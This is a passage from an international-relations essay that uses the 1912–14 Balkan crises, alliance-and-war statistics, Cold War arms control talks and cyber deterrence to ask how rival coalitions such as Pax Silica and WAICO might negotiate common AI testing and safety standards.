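Both readings are consistent with the sequence of events. Before 30 July, governments mostly chose to close off bargaining, and their alliances affected those choices by making some risks look smaller and some losses larger. From 30 July, military plans played a larger role. Treaty obligations compelled governments to do very little until Germany had declared war.

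### The London conference of 1912 and 1913

Eighteen months before the July 1914 crisis, the same great powers, in nearly the same alliances, had settled a similar one. In the autumn of 1912, Serbia and its Balkan partners defeated the Ottoman Empire, and Serbian troops reached the Adriatic. Austria-Hungary refused to let Serbia keep a port there and mobilised part of its army. Russia supported Serbia.

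The ambassadors of the six great powers met in London from December 1912 to August 1913, with Grey as chair. Russia stopped supporting Serbia's demand for a port, and the powers created an independent Albania between Serbia and the sea. In return, Austria-Hungary let Serbia have several inland towns it had wanted to include in Albania. When Montenegro seized Scutari, which the powers had assigned to Albania, a naval blockade and an Austrian threat of force made it withdraw.

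Russia had good reasons to compromise. Christensen and Snyder report that an emergency review found its military stocks too low for a war. Its officials also believed that Germany was restraining Austria-Hungary. France, if anything, wanted Russian military measures more than Russia did. Raymond Poincaré, then the French premier, told the Russian ambassador that France would fight if Russia did. Russia still made a deal, even though its strongest ally was pressing it to be firmer.

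The alliances were much the same in 1912 and 1914, so they cannot by themselves explain why one crisis ended in a settlement and the other in a war. *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (Levy and Mulligan, 2021) extends this argument to all slowly changing causes, because Europe had also avoided a great-power war in the crises of 1905, 1908–9 and 1911. It focuses instead on changes in the Balkans. The wars of 1912 and 1913 enlarged Serbia and rearranged the region's alliances, and both changes mattered to the great powers' own security. The assassination also removed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, who had been the most effective opponent of war in Vienna.

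The London settlement had also left Vienna dissatisfied. In October 1913 Austria-Hungary sent Serbia its own ultimatum over Albania, and Serbia backed down within days. Austrian leaders could conclude that threats worked faster than conferences. They now had less to gain from mediation and more from acting alone, so the bargaining range narrowed even though the treaties had not changed.

The alliances may still have been necessary for a general war, even if they were not sufficient to cause one. They had also tightened in practice, as French and Russian officers agreed on earlier and larger offensives.

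### Objections to the chain-gang theory

Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, rejects the theory's logic, drawing on research showing that allies often restrain each other. He also argues that chain-ganging did not cause the outbreak of the First World War, the theory's best-known example. The events of early July 1914 support him on the second point, because Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary to act before it had marched, when Germany could have refused.

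Christensen and Snyder replied the same year, in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914*, that Tierney had criticised a theory they did not hold. They said they had tried to explain why European wars spread across the whole continent, not why they started. Their 1990 article largely supports this, since it describes alliances turning local disputes into global ones. But it also quotes with approval Waltz's claim that if Austria-Hungary marched, "Germany had to follow", so Tierney's reading is understandable.

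A theory of how wars spread can explain why Austria-Hungary's quarrel with Serbia endangered Belgium in 1914, but not why Austria-Hungary refused to negotiate over it in the first place.

John Vasquez (1997) had raised a different objection in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, using a test from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Under this test, scholars may repair a failed theory, but the repaired version should make a new prediction that turns out to be true. Vasquez compares only adding explanations for the failures to a bet of "Heads, I win; tails, you lose," because the theories come to contradict one another and some version will fit whatever happens.

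Chain-ganging and buck-passing seem open to this charge, because one predicts that allies will do too much and the other too little. *現實主義典範的進步或退化* (陳, 2003), a Taiwanese review of the debate, lists both among the theories Vasquez criticised on these grounds. Christensen and Snyder replied in *Progressive Research on Degenerate Alliances* (1997) that their version explains more than Waltz's, remains simple and has worked in new areas.

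Their answer is partly fair, because they say in advance which mistake to expect from which belief. But their own evidence raises a harder problem. In September 1938 the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians that an attack on Germany's western fortifications would be a bloody repeat of the Somme, but he told the British that a joint offensive would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder concede that French leaders often exaggerated the strength of defences to justify a policy they already preferred. If beliefs about attack and defence can follow from policy, it is harder to know how much those beliefs caused the policy.

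### Counting alliances and wars

Statistical studies don't depend on a single crisis, but they have to reduce alliances and wars to numbers. Melvin Small and J. David Singer, who collected much of the early data, counted 50 wars between states that each caused more than 1,000 battle deaths in *Patterns in International Warfare, 1816-1965* (1970). They measured the size of each war by the total months its participants spent fighting. Of the 209 pairs of states that fought on opposite sides, 21 percent had been allies in an earlier war and 19 percent had been enemies. Over the long run, at least, alliances did little to determine who would fight whom.

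*Alliance Aggregation and the Onset of War* (1968) compared the amount of war with the share of states in alliances and the degree to which those alliances formed two camps. It identified 112 alliances between 1815 and 1945. More alliances and a sharper division were associated with more war in the twentieth century but less war in the nineteenth.

A reversal like this makes a simple causal link doubtful. Governments also seek allies when they expect a war, so danger can produce alliances as well as result from them. Singer and Small tried to limit this problem by leaving out pacts that states signed less than three months before a war they fought in. This rule excluded the Nazi-Soviet pact of August 1939, even though it affected how the Second World War began.

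Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War* (1978) grouped states by how similar their alliance commitments were and examined whether the groups became tighter over time. In the twentieth century, wars tended to follow periods of rising tightness, while the number of groups mattered little. He did not find the same pattern in the nineteenth century. For observers of two coalitions today, his result suggests paying more attention to whether members' commitments are converging than to how many members each side has.

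In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) separated alliances by what their members promised and studied when states started militarised disputes between 1816 and 1944. These disputes include threats and shows of force as well as wars. A state was less likely to start a dispute with a target whose allies had promised to defend it. It was more likely to start one when its own allies had promised to join an attack, or when outside powers had promised to stay neutral. Earlier studies often grouped these promises together, which could hide their opposite effects.

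Later studies disagree about whether defence pacts deter attacks. Jesse Johnson and Leeds extended the analysis to 2001 in *Defense Pacts* (2011) and again found that defensive promises discouraged attacks, without making the states that received them more aggressive. In *Do Alliances Really Deter?* (2015), Michael Kenwick, Vasquez and Matthew Powers compared states before and after they formed alliances and found little sign of deterrence. Leeds and Johnson objected that this comparison does not test the theory properly. The results depend heavily on the comparison group, because states that seek defence pacts are often already in danger.

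In *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015), Michael Beckley reviewed American military disputes from 1948 to 2010 and found only five possible cases of entrapment, in which allies drew the United States into a conflict: two crises over Taiwan, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. He considers even these doubtful. The United States could usually avoid unwelcome commitments because it had many allies, could use loopholes in its treaties, and could restrain its partners. His findings fit Waltz's expectation that a superpower can stay out of its allies' quarrels, but they cover only conflicts in which the United States took part, not agreements that Washington never pursued because an ally might object.

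### From wars to safety standards

All these studies have that gap, because they measure wars and military disputes rather than failed talks. Governments that cannot agree on a test this year can try again next year, whereas the diplomats of 1914 had only days. Data on wars also tend to omit successful negotiations, because no war follows them. A correlation between alliances and war is therefore not a valid estimate of how much Pax Silica or WAICO reduces the chance of a common standard.

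Chain-ganging applies only partly to AI, since neither coalition is a defence pact. The United States and China also lead frontier AI by a wide margin, which makes the situation look more like Waltz's world of two superpowers than Europe in 1914. The United States could lose most Pax Silica members and keep its position, but *L* is large for the partners that supply its chips and chipmaking machines.

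Beliefs about the speed of AI progress could have the same effect as the belief before 1914 that attackers had the advantage. An official who thinks a lead of a few months will be decisive has little reason to wait to see whether a rival keeps to a standard, and good reason to treat any setback to an important supplier as a setback to their own country. Christensen and Snyder advise policymakers to concentrate on such perceptions because they are easier to change than the number of great powers. In AI, that could mean publishing better evidence on how much advantage a short lead gives.

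Austria-Hungary accepted the settlement reached at the London conference, came to regret it, and in July 1914 was determined to avoid another like it. A government that signed a common AI testing rule and later decided that the rule had mainly helped its rival could likewise become less willing to negotiate over incident reporting or limits on capabilities. A modest rule that both sides still think fair after two years may therefore do more for later agreements than an ambitious one that either side resents.

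Buck-passing may be the more immediate danger for loose coalitions. Skilled evaluators are expensive, and a government that confronts a powerful AI company risks losing investment. Each member would prefer another to pay these costs, and can assume that American or British testers will catch anything serious. Tighter commitments could help if they required members to share the work of testing, but would make matters worse if they required members to reject the rival bloc's test results.

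To test directly whether blocs close off bargaining, researchers could start with negotiations instead of wars. They could list every attempt to agree on a technical or safety rule across rival groups, including attempts that governments abandoned early, and compare the outcomes as the groups tightened or loosened. They could also check the records for objections from allies. Cold War arms control offers some of the best material, because both superpowers negotiated for decades while leading formal alliances.

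## Did the Cold War blocs hinder or help arms control?

During the Cold War, the United States led NATO and the Soviet Union led the Warsaw Pact. Both military alliances were far more rigid than Pax Silica or WAICO, yet the two sides reached several major arms control agreements. Allies delayed or narrowed many of these agreements. They seldom stopped an agreement that both superpowers wanted, though they may have kept some talks from starting.

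### The NATO nuclear force and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids states with nuclear weapons to transfer them to anyone, and forbids other states to receive them. For years, a United States plan for its own allies was the main obstacle to agreeing on that rule.

By 1960 thousands of American nuclear weapons were in Western Europe. Allied forces could own the aircraft and missiles to carry them, but the United States would keep the warheads unless its president released them in war. West Germany wanted more say, and Washington worried that it might build a bomb of its own. In December 1960 the United States proposed a Multilateral Force, which in its later form was to consist of ships armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several NATO countries. According to Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, Washington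 hoped this would give West Germany a voice while ruling out an independent German arsenal. Soviet leaders feared it would instead bring West Germany closer to such an arsenal. Their ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, predicted that West Germany would first get the force to adopt majority voting, which would remove the American veto over firing the missiles.

The Soviet Union's allies made the dispute harder to settle. In October 1963 Nikita Khrushchev told them he would accept NATO's nuclear sharing as long as a treaty kept the weapons out of West German hands. Polish leader Władysław Gomułka objected vehemently and wanted an explicit ban on multilateral forces. East Germany wanted Moscow to at least keep opposing the force in public. A few weeks later Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko told President Kennedy that Moscow would sign a treaty if the United States dropped the plan. A Warsaw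 Pact summit in January 1965 recommitted Moscow to that position. According to an American paper in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, East German leader Walter Ulbricht had worried before the summit that Moscow would not hold firm, and was satisfied after it.

Western allies weakened the plan for the force. France opposed it because it would strengthen American leadership, and Britain, uneasy about German access, proposed an alternative that President Johnson thought unworkable. Johnson stopped pressing the allies in December 1964 but did not renounce the idea. The PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), a Russian account, calls the force "a serious stumbling block".

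The two governments' 1965 drafts were far apart. The American text banned transfers into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, which left room for a jointly controlled force. The Soviet text barred non-nuclear states from taking part in the "ownership, control or use" of nuclear weapons. Spurgeon Keeny, an official on the US National Security Council, thought this would also outlaw NATO's existing arrangements. He correctly predicted that Moscow would give up that wording if Washington gave up the force.

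West Germany still needed something in return. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, proposed a committee where allies could discuss nuclear planning. Officials called this the "software" solution, as opposed to the "hardware" of shared weapons. In September 1966 Chancellor Ludwig Erhard told Johnson that nobody expected hardware any longer, provided Germans knew what voice they would have in strategy. That same week in New York, American and Soviet negotiators drafted the treaty articles on transferring nuclear weapons. The Soviets dropped their proposed bans on participation, training and stationing weapons on allied territory. The Americans accepted wording that ruled out transfers through a group of states, which also ruled out the Multilateral Force. In December NATO created a Nuclear Planning Group with a permanent West German seat.

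The treaty does not mention allied consultation, and American officials held that it allowed whatever it did not prohibit. When West German diplomats brought twelve questions about this in January 1967, Washington reduced them to four, wrote answers, and gave a copy to the Soviet delegation, which took it without comment. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, needed the Soviets to stay silent because he feared that a public contradiction from Moscow would give German and Italian opponents of the treaty a pretext.

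Allies continued to delay the treaty. In the spring of 1967 the United States paused the talks for eight weeks to consult them about inspections of civilian nuclear sites. Some wanted Europe's own atomic agency to carry out the inspections. In August the superpowers presented a joint draft with the inspection article blank. They filled it in five months later, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, 21 months after the negotiators had settled the question of transferring nuclear weapons.

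Alberque has worked on arms control for the Pentagon and NATO, and he was answering a Russian charge that nuclear sharing breaks the treaty. The PIR Center says only that the Soviet Union "allegedly" accepted the more limited form of sharing. But in both accounts, the compromise followed a change in the American plan. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) presents the episode as a case of US-Soviet cooperation, while Hal Brands's *Non-Proliferation and the Dynamics of the Middle Cold War* (2007) stresses that each superpower had to contend with its own allies as well as its rival.

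Besides the change in the alliance plan, China's first nuclear test in October 1964 gave both superpowers another reason to want a treaty. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a view like the historian Leopoldo Nuti's, that mutual vulnerability had to come first. Even so, the two governments, which both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, spent about three years arguing over a proposed force that was never created.

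### Fifteen years of talks in Vienna

In October 1973 the two alliances began talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions, which were meant to cut troops in central Europe. The talks closed on 2 February 1989. A British minister told Parliament that they had "failed to produce any agreement" (Hansard (1989)).

Hopmann (1978), in *Bargaining Within and Between Alliances on MBFR*, studied the first four years and interviewed officials from both sides. Hopmann argued that as long as an alliance holds together, its toughest member sets the minimum that the whole alliance will accept. NATO and the Warsaw Pact disagreed about four things:

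- **The size of the cuts.** NATO wanted both sides to come down to about 700,000 ground troops. The Warsaw Pact wanted equal percentage cuts, amounting to about 17 percent.
- **What to count.** NATO wanted to limit ground troops and remove some Soviet tanks, while the Pact also wanted to cut air forces and nuclear weapons.
- **Whose forces to limit.** NATO wanted one ceiling for each alliance, and the Pact wanted limits on each country.
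- **The order of withdrawal.** NATO wanted American and Soviet troops to leave first. The Pact would not start until the other countries had committed themselves to cuts.

The dispute over national limits fits Hopmann's argument best. West Germany refused any such limit because it wanted to be free to replace troops an ally withdrew and did not want a treaty to single it out. Other NATO members were less worried but supported West Germany. The Pact worried about the size of West Germany's forces, which under NATO's proposal could have made up 462,000 of the alliance's 900,000 ground and air personnel in the area.

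NATO sometimes went ahead with a proposal despite an ally's objection. In December 1975 it adopted an American proposal to withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads, 54 aircraft and 36 missile launchers if the Soviet Union withdrew a tank army with about 1,700 tanks. Italy opposed the offer but lay outside the area of the cuts and could not block it. West Germany also disliked the offer, but went along because it did not want Washington to blame it for a stalemate and bring troops home. Its condition was that NATO make such an offer only once. The Warsaw Pact replied that the offer did not go far enough, partly because it left out British and French nuclear weapons.

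The dispute over troop numbers was a more basic obstacle than any ally's veto. In the figures Hopmann used, the Pact had 899,000 ground troops in the area and NATO had 792,000. NATO's plan would have removed about 198,000 Pact troops and 92,000 of its own to bring both sides to a common ceiling. A 17 percent cut on both sides would have reduced the Pact's lead from 107,000 to about 89,000. Every NATO member supported the common ceiling, though the United States and the Benelux countries might have settled for rough equality. Bluth, who used newly opened Eastern archives, writes that the Pact tried to preserve its advantages while constraining West Germany. Even if the superpowers had negotiated alone, they would still have disagreed about whether the Soviet Union should give up its lead.

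Several governments were also willing to go without a treaty. As long as the talks continued, American presidents had an argument against senators who wanted to bring troops home. Many Italian officials would have been happy to see the talks fail, and France stayed out and tried to obstruct them. Freedman concludes in *Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions* that governments had started the talks for political purposes without a clear basis for agreement. In *MBFR*, Dean faults NATO for trying to solve its military problem by getting the Pact to make larger cuts, although the treaty of 1990 did solve it that way.

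### The treaty of 1990

New talks on conventional forces began in Vienna in March 1989, and 22 states signed a treaty on 19 November 1990. It sorted them into two groups according to the alliance treaties they had signed, and set the same limits for each group between the Atlantic and the Urals. The *CFE Treaty* (1990) gives combined totals, of which each group received half:

| Equipment | Ceiling for each group |
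|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 |

The failed talks were also between the two alliances, and NATO had proposed equal ceilings from the start. So neither the alliance-to-alliance format nor the proposal of equal ceilings can explain why the second attempt worked.

Soviet policy explains much more. In June 1988 Georgy Arbatov, an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, urged him to press for an end to the imbalances in conventional forces and for a Soviet cut of 500,000 troops. Documents from the National Security Archive show that the leadership still intended the cut to be part of a mutual reduction. By December Gorbachev had changed his mind, and he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would make the cut "unilaterally" and that its allies had agreed to the withdrawal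 of tank forces (Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Address* (1988)).

The British government estimated that his announcement would reduce the Pact's lead in tanks and artillery only from about 3:1 to 2.5:1 (Hansard (1988)). For every 100 NATO tanks, the Pact's excess would fall from 200 to 150, leaving three quarters of it for a treaty to remove. According to an encyclopedia entry on the *CFE Treaty*, the treaty forced steep Soviet reductions and barely affected NATO, an outcome that would have been "inconceivable" if the Cold War had not been nearly over.

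The new talks also covered a much larger area, counted weapons instead of troops, and included France. They took place as the Warsaw Pact was breaking up. By early 1990 Hungary and Czechoslovakia had arranged for Soviet troops to leave, so Moscow was no longer bargaining for a united bloc. Gorbachev had announced his cuts eleven months before the Berlin Wall opened, so the bloc's collapse probably wasn't the only reason the treaty succeeded, though it may help to explain how quickly the talks finished.

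The group structure did help once Moscow had accepted equality. Each alliance could divide its total among its own members, so the two sides did not have to bargain over every country's share. The treaty also limited any single country to about a third of the combined total, which for tanks meant 13,300 of 40,000. Hopmann had suggested a similar compromise in 1978 that would limit any one country's share of its alliance's ceiling. Governments dealt with the size of the German army separately, and in August 1990 West Germany declared that a united Germany would keep no more than 370,000 troops.

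But the groups soon went out of date. The Pact dissolved in 1991, and after the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states had to divide the Soviet share among themselves at Tashkent in May 1992 (Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2023)). Several former Pact members later joined NATO while the treaty still listed them in the eastern group. A revised version with national ceilings never came into force, and Russia withdrew from the treaty in 2023. An AI standard with separate terms for Pax Silica and WAICO would have the same weakness, and Kazakhstan, which belongs to both, would not fit the division even at the start.

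### Missiles that belonged to an ally

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The treaty was bilateral, but NATO had made the original decision to deploy new American missiles in Europe, and some of the missiles in dispute belonged to allies.

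In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in five European countries in response to new Soviet ones, and offered to negotiate about both. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983, and negotiations resumed in 1985. Supporters of strong coalitions can point out that the Soviet Union gave up its missiles only after NATO had something comparable to give up. But Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, was more willing than earlier Soviet leaders to accept unequal cuts and foreign inspectors, which may also explain the Soviet decision.

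The Soviet Union had long wanted to count British and French missiles in arms agreements. The United States refused to bargain over weapons it did not own, and Gorbachev dropped the demand in 1986. West Germany's 72 Pershing Ia missiles were harder to exclude, because the missiles were German but their nuclear warheads were American. In 1987 Soviet negotiators insisted that these be eliminated too. The United States replied that a bilateral treaty could not cover an ally's missiles.

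Chancellor Helmut Kohl settled the question on 26 August 1987 by announcing, against resistance from conservatives in his own coalition, that West Germany would scrap its missiles once the superpowers had eliminated theirs. The treaty therefore did not have to name the West German missiles. The United States kept to its principle of not negotiating away allied weapons, and the Soviet Union secured a commitment that the missiles would be scrapped.

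Other allies made the treaty stricter. An earlier version would have let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads on missiles in Asia, within range of Japan. The Japanese government objected, and in July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to give up those warheads too. Allies also had to help with verification. The five countries that hosted American missiles signed a separate agreement to let Soviet inspectors into their bases.

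### Exporters from both blocs

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the closest Cold War parallel to a shared AI safety standard. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1975 seven exporters began meeting in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. By 1977 the group had fifteen members, including Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, as well as neutral Sweden and Switzerland.

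The supplier governments listed nuclear materials and equipment and set conditions for exporting them. The buyer had to promise not to use an item for a nuclear explosion, accept international inspection of it, protect it from theft, and get the supplier's consent before passing on the most sensitive items. The suppliers also agreed to show restraint in selling plants that could make material for bombs. Each government committed to the guidelines in a letter to the International Atomic Energy Agency, rather than by treaty, and applied them under its own export laws. The agency published the guidelines in 1978.

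The main disagreement in the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not follow bloc lines. Canada and the Soviet Union were among those that wanted to sell only to countries that opened all their nuclear sites to inspection. France and West Germany objected. France had a large export deal at stake with Pakistan, and West Germany had one with Brazil. France also had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group did not adopt the condition until 1992.

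Both superpowers wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, the shared interest behind the collusion theory, and their companies rarely competed for the same customers. The members also gave up little by accepting the rule, since it limited their sales to others, not the weapons they kept. A common rule on exporting dangerous AI capabilities would be fairly similar. A rule on testing would be harder to agree on because it would apply to the members' own laboratories.

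### Neutral go-betweens at Helsinki

The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe brought together 35 states, including members of both alliances and neutral and non-aligned countries. It produced the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political declaration on borders, trade, human rights and military transparency. Finland and Switzerland, both neutral, hosted the talks. Diplomats from neutral countries also led informal drafting groups, because each alliance distrusted the other's drafts.

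The West wanted freer contact between people in East and West, for example, while the Soviet Union wanted the text to respect each state's own laws. In 1974 neutral diplomats put together a compromise that placed a state's right to make its own laws in the general principles. The section on human contacts referred to those principles without repeating the right.

Neutral governments had more trouble when relations between the blocs worsened. In December 1981, days after Poland's government imposed martial law, they proposed a complete final text at the follow-up meeting in Madrid, but Western governments would not sign it. Their revised draft of March 1983 became the basis of the document that all 35 states adopted that September.

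Military transparency improved slowly. In 1975 states agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. A 1986 agreement in Stockholm lowered the threshold to 13,000, doubled the notice to 42 days, and allowed inspections on the ground. Neutral states helped draft both agreements, but inspections became possible only when Gorbachev dropped the traditional Soviet objection to them.

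Neutral states had their own aims. In May 1988 they joined NATO in insisting on stronger Soviet commitments on human rights before the new conventional arms talks could begin (Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit*). Sweden and Switzerland, which relied on calling up reservists quickly, also resisted rules that would have exposed their mobilisation plans. Similarly, a state that hosted AI tests for both sides might want to keep some of its own companies' information out of them.

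### Comparing the cases

| Case | Allied obstacle | How governments dealt with it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The planned NATO nuclear force | Washington dropped it and gave West Germany a role in planning | Transfer wording in 1966, treaty in 1968 |
| Force reduction talks, 1973–89 | West Germany's refusal of national limits | They did not resolve it | No treaty |
| Conventional forces treaty | Fear of a large German army | A limit on any one country's share, and a separate German pledge | Treaty in 1990 |
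| INF Treaty | West Germany's Pershing Ia missiles | Kohl promised to scrap them | Treaty in 1987 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | French and West German export interests | Members left out the strictest condition | Common guidelines, published in 1978 |
| Helsinki process | Each bloc's distrust of the other's drafts | Neutral states wrote compromises | Final Act in 1975, stricter military rules in 1986 |

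West Germany appears in five of the six rows. It was the ally Moscow feared most and one of the allies Washington was most reluctant to offend. In three cases governments handled its objections outside the main text: in the American answers of 1967, Kohl's announcement, and the German troop pledge of 1990. This let West Germany accept restrictions without being singled out in a treaty. A Pax Silica member that objected to part of a US-Chinese testing agreement might likewise find the agreement easier to accept if it could make its own separate statement.

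Agreement also depended on who controlled the weapons in dispute. Washington could give up the Multilateral Force because the force could not exist without American warheads. It had no such control over French missiles, and the INF Treaty became possible only after Moscow stopped asking for concessions on them. In AI, Washington has considerable power over access to American models, but it would need Dutch consent to promise anything about ASML's machines.

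The cases only partly support the view that blocs obstruct agreement. Polish and East German pressure helped harden the Soviet position in 1963, and West German concerns shaped almost every text. But when the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a deal, they usually found a way to satisfy the ally or work around it. The longest failure came when the two disagreed about whether the Soviet Union should keep its military advantage.

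### Talks that never began

These negotiations all got far enough to leave a record, so looking only at them may understate how much blocs obstructed arms control. Suppose allies object to ten proposals. Eight are dropped as a result before talks begin, and the other two become treaties. A historian who studied only the negotiations would find that allied objections had never prevented a treaty, even though they had stopped eight of the ten proposals.

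In 1957 Poland's foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, proposed a zone without nuclear weapons in Central Europe. Western governments rejected the idea because it tended to perpetuate the division of Germany. According to Hopmann, disagreement over Germany and Berlin prevented serious negotiations on European security for about fifteen years. Talks became possible only after West Germany changed its policy under Willy Brandt and signed treaties with the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany between 1970 and 1972.

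The German question also held up talks about the superpowers' own long-range weapons, even though America's ally West Germany would not have taken part in them. Lawrence Weiler, a former American arms control official, recalled that Moscow would not discuss limits on these weapons until it knew whether West Germany would get nuclear weapons (Arms Control Association's *Lawrence Weiler*). On the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed, Washington announced that the talks would take place, which Weiler said was no coincidence.

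Historians can look for more such cases, but the Warsaw Pact's archives opened late and only partly. For AI, the most useful records would be of proposals that American or Chinese officials dropped after a partner objected, but neither government has much reason to publish those records.

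## How nuclear and digital deterrence change bargaining between blocs

The Cold War superpowers could usually work around an ally's objection, partly because nuclear weapons protected each of them whether or not the ally stayed loyal. Governments that compete over AI also threaten one another with cyber retaliation, sabotage of AI projects, and the loss of chips or models. These digital threats do less damage than nuclear ones and are harder to trace, so they affect alliances and negotiations differently.

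### Secure second strike

Deterrence works by making an attack cost more than it is worth. If an attacker would gain *G*, and the victim would retaliate with probability *q* and inflict harm *H*, the attacker should hold back when

*qH* > *G*.

A country can retaliate only with weapons that survive the first attack. If it has 1,000 nuclear warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95 percent of them, the remaining 50 could destroy 50 cities. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after such an attack a secure second strike. Submarines made this ability much more reliable, because an attacker could not find them all at once. The United States sent its first submarine with nuclear-armed ballistic missiles on patrol in November 1960, and the Soviet Union later built a comparable fleet.

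Once both could retaliate in this way, *H* was so large that even a small *q* was enough to deter. With a gain of 20 and a harm of 1,000, for example, a 3 percent chance of retaliation is enough. Almost any settlement was also better for both sides than nuclear war, which gave them a very wide bargaining range in a crisis. The effect was weaker in ordinary talks. Nobody expected a nuclear war if the Vienna talks on troop numbers failed, so governments could let them drag on for fifteen years.

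### Two effects on allies

A superpower with a secure second strike could lose an ally and still deter an attack on itself, which left it freer to make deals without asking its allies. In October 1962, after the United States had discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw them without consulting Fidel Castro, who heard about it from the news. President Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey without telling the Turkish government. Castro then refused to let UN inspectors into Cuba, but this didn't stop the deal. Soviet crews instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships so that American aircraft and warships could count them.

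Deals like this gave allies reason to wonder whether a superpower would risk its own cities for theirs. Extended deterrence, the threat to retaliate for an attack on an ally, is less believable than a threat to retaliate for an attack on one's own country. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. France kept its own nuclear force and left NATO's military command in 1966.

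Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary at the time, thought that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation would deter the Soviet Union, but that Europeans needed a 95 percent chance to feel safe. The United States tried to reassure them with visits, consultations and troops. The strategist Thomas Schelling wrote that the small American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet army, and that its purpose was to ensure that an attack would kill Americans, so that the war could not end there.

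Nuclear deterrence therefore made the superpowers less dependent on their allies and the allies more dependent on them. It widened the range of deals the superpowers could make about their own weapons. They had less room to make deals that affected an ally's protection, such as those involving West Germany, because they needed to reassure the ally.

### How much a digital threat can deter

Most cyberattacks do far less damage than a nuclear weapon, so the probability of retaliation, *q*, matters much more. If an attacker would gain 20 from an attack and suffer a harm of 30 from retaliation, it holds back only if *q* is above two thirds. To retaliate, the victim must identify the attacker and then decide to act. If the chance of identifying the attacker is 80 percent and the chance of then acting is 70 percent, *q* is 56 percent and the attack goes ahead.

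Strong defences also deter attacks, by lowering *G*. If better security halves the expected gain to 10, the same 56 percent is more than enough to deter an attack. This works even if the defender does not know who might attack, and a patched server threatens a rival less than a new weapon does.

Weak threats also give rivals less reason to bargain. When talks on cyber rules fail, states go on hacking one another much as before, and most governments tolerate that. They would not tolerate digital damage on the scale of a war, or a rival's AI project that looked likely to make every other state defenceless.

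### Attribution and the attack on Albania

Early-warning satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes and show where it came from. Attributing a cyberattack to its perpetrator with enough confidence to act usually takes much longer.

On 15 July 2022, attackers damaged Albanian government networks with software that encrypted and erased data, and online public services went down. The attackers had entered the networks about 14 months earlier. Albania had given refuge to members of an Iranian opposition group, which made Iran an obvious suspect. Microsoft and the FBI helped investigate. On 7 September, 54 days after the attack, Prime Minister Edi Rama blamed Iran, broke off diplomatic relations and gave Iranian embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Iran denied responsibility.

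Albania's NATO allies condemned the attack, and two days after Rama's announcement the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. US Cyber Command also sent a team to search Albanian networks for intruders. Allied support did not immediately stop the campaign, as a second attack disrupted Albania's border-control system around the time of the sanctions.

In this case, the need for attribution drew a small ally closer to those who could investigate for it. But the delay gave other allies time to examine the evidence and choose how much to do, and none of them had to fight. On balance, slow attribution loosens blocs. It also narrows the bargaining range, because a promise not to attack is worth less when the victim may never be able to prove the other side broke it.

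### What NATO promised in 2014

At a summit in Wales in September 2014, NATO's leaders declared cyber defence part of collective defence. They deliberately did not say how serious a cyberattack would have to be to trigger Article 5, the treaty clause that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. Members would decide case by case in the North Atlantic Council.

The Council acts by consensus, so any of the 28 members at the time could have blocked a decision. Even under Article 5, each member decides what help is necessary. In 2021 the allies added that several smaller cyberattacks could together count as an armed attack, again without giving a number. Rama's government considered invoking Article 5 over the Iranian attack but did not.

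A vague promise of protection reassures an ally less but also gives it less encouragement to escalate a quarrel. Much of the help that Albania received, such as finding intruders and repairing networks, required no threat against Iran. This kind of protection keeps a bloc fairly loose and slightly widens the bargaining range, since a leader can support its ally and still talk to the rival. The range would narrow if an ally insisted on retaliation before agreeing to any talks.

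Pax Silica offers even less because it is not a defence pact. A member such as the United Arab Emirates, which is not in NATO and has no comparable treaty with the United States, would have to negotiate help after an attack.

### Damage, demonstrations and speed

Digital damage can look like an ordinary fault, whereas a nuclear explosion leaves a government little choice about whether to acknowledge it. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran around 2009. Its creators designed it to make the failures look mechanical. A government that discovers such damage can keep it quiet, which loosens blocs because its allies then face little public pressure to take sides. Low visibility can also widen the range of settlements leaders can accept in a crisis, because they can make concessions without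 appearing to give in to force. But voters and legislators who never see the damage won't press for rules to prevent it.

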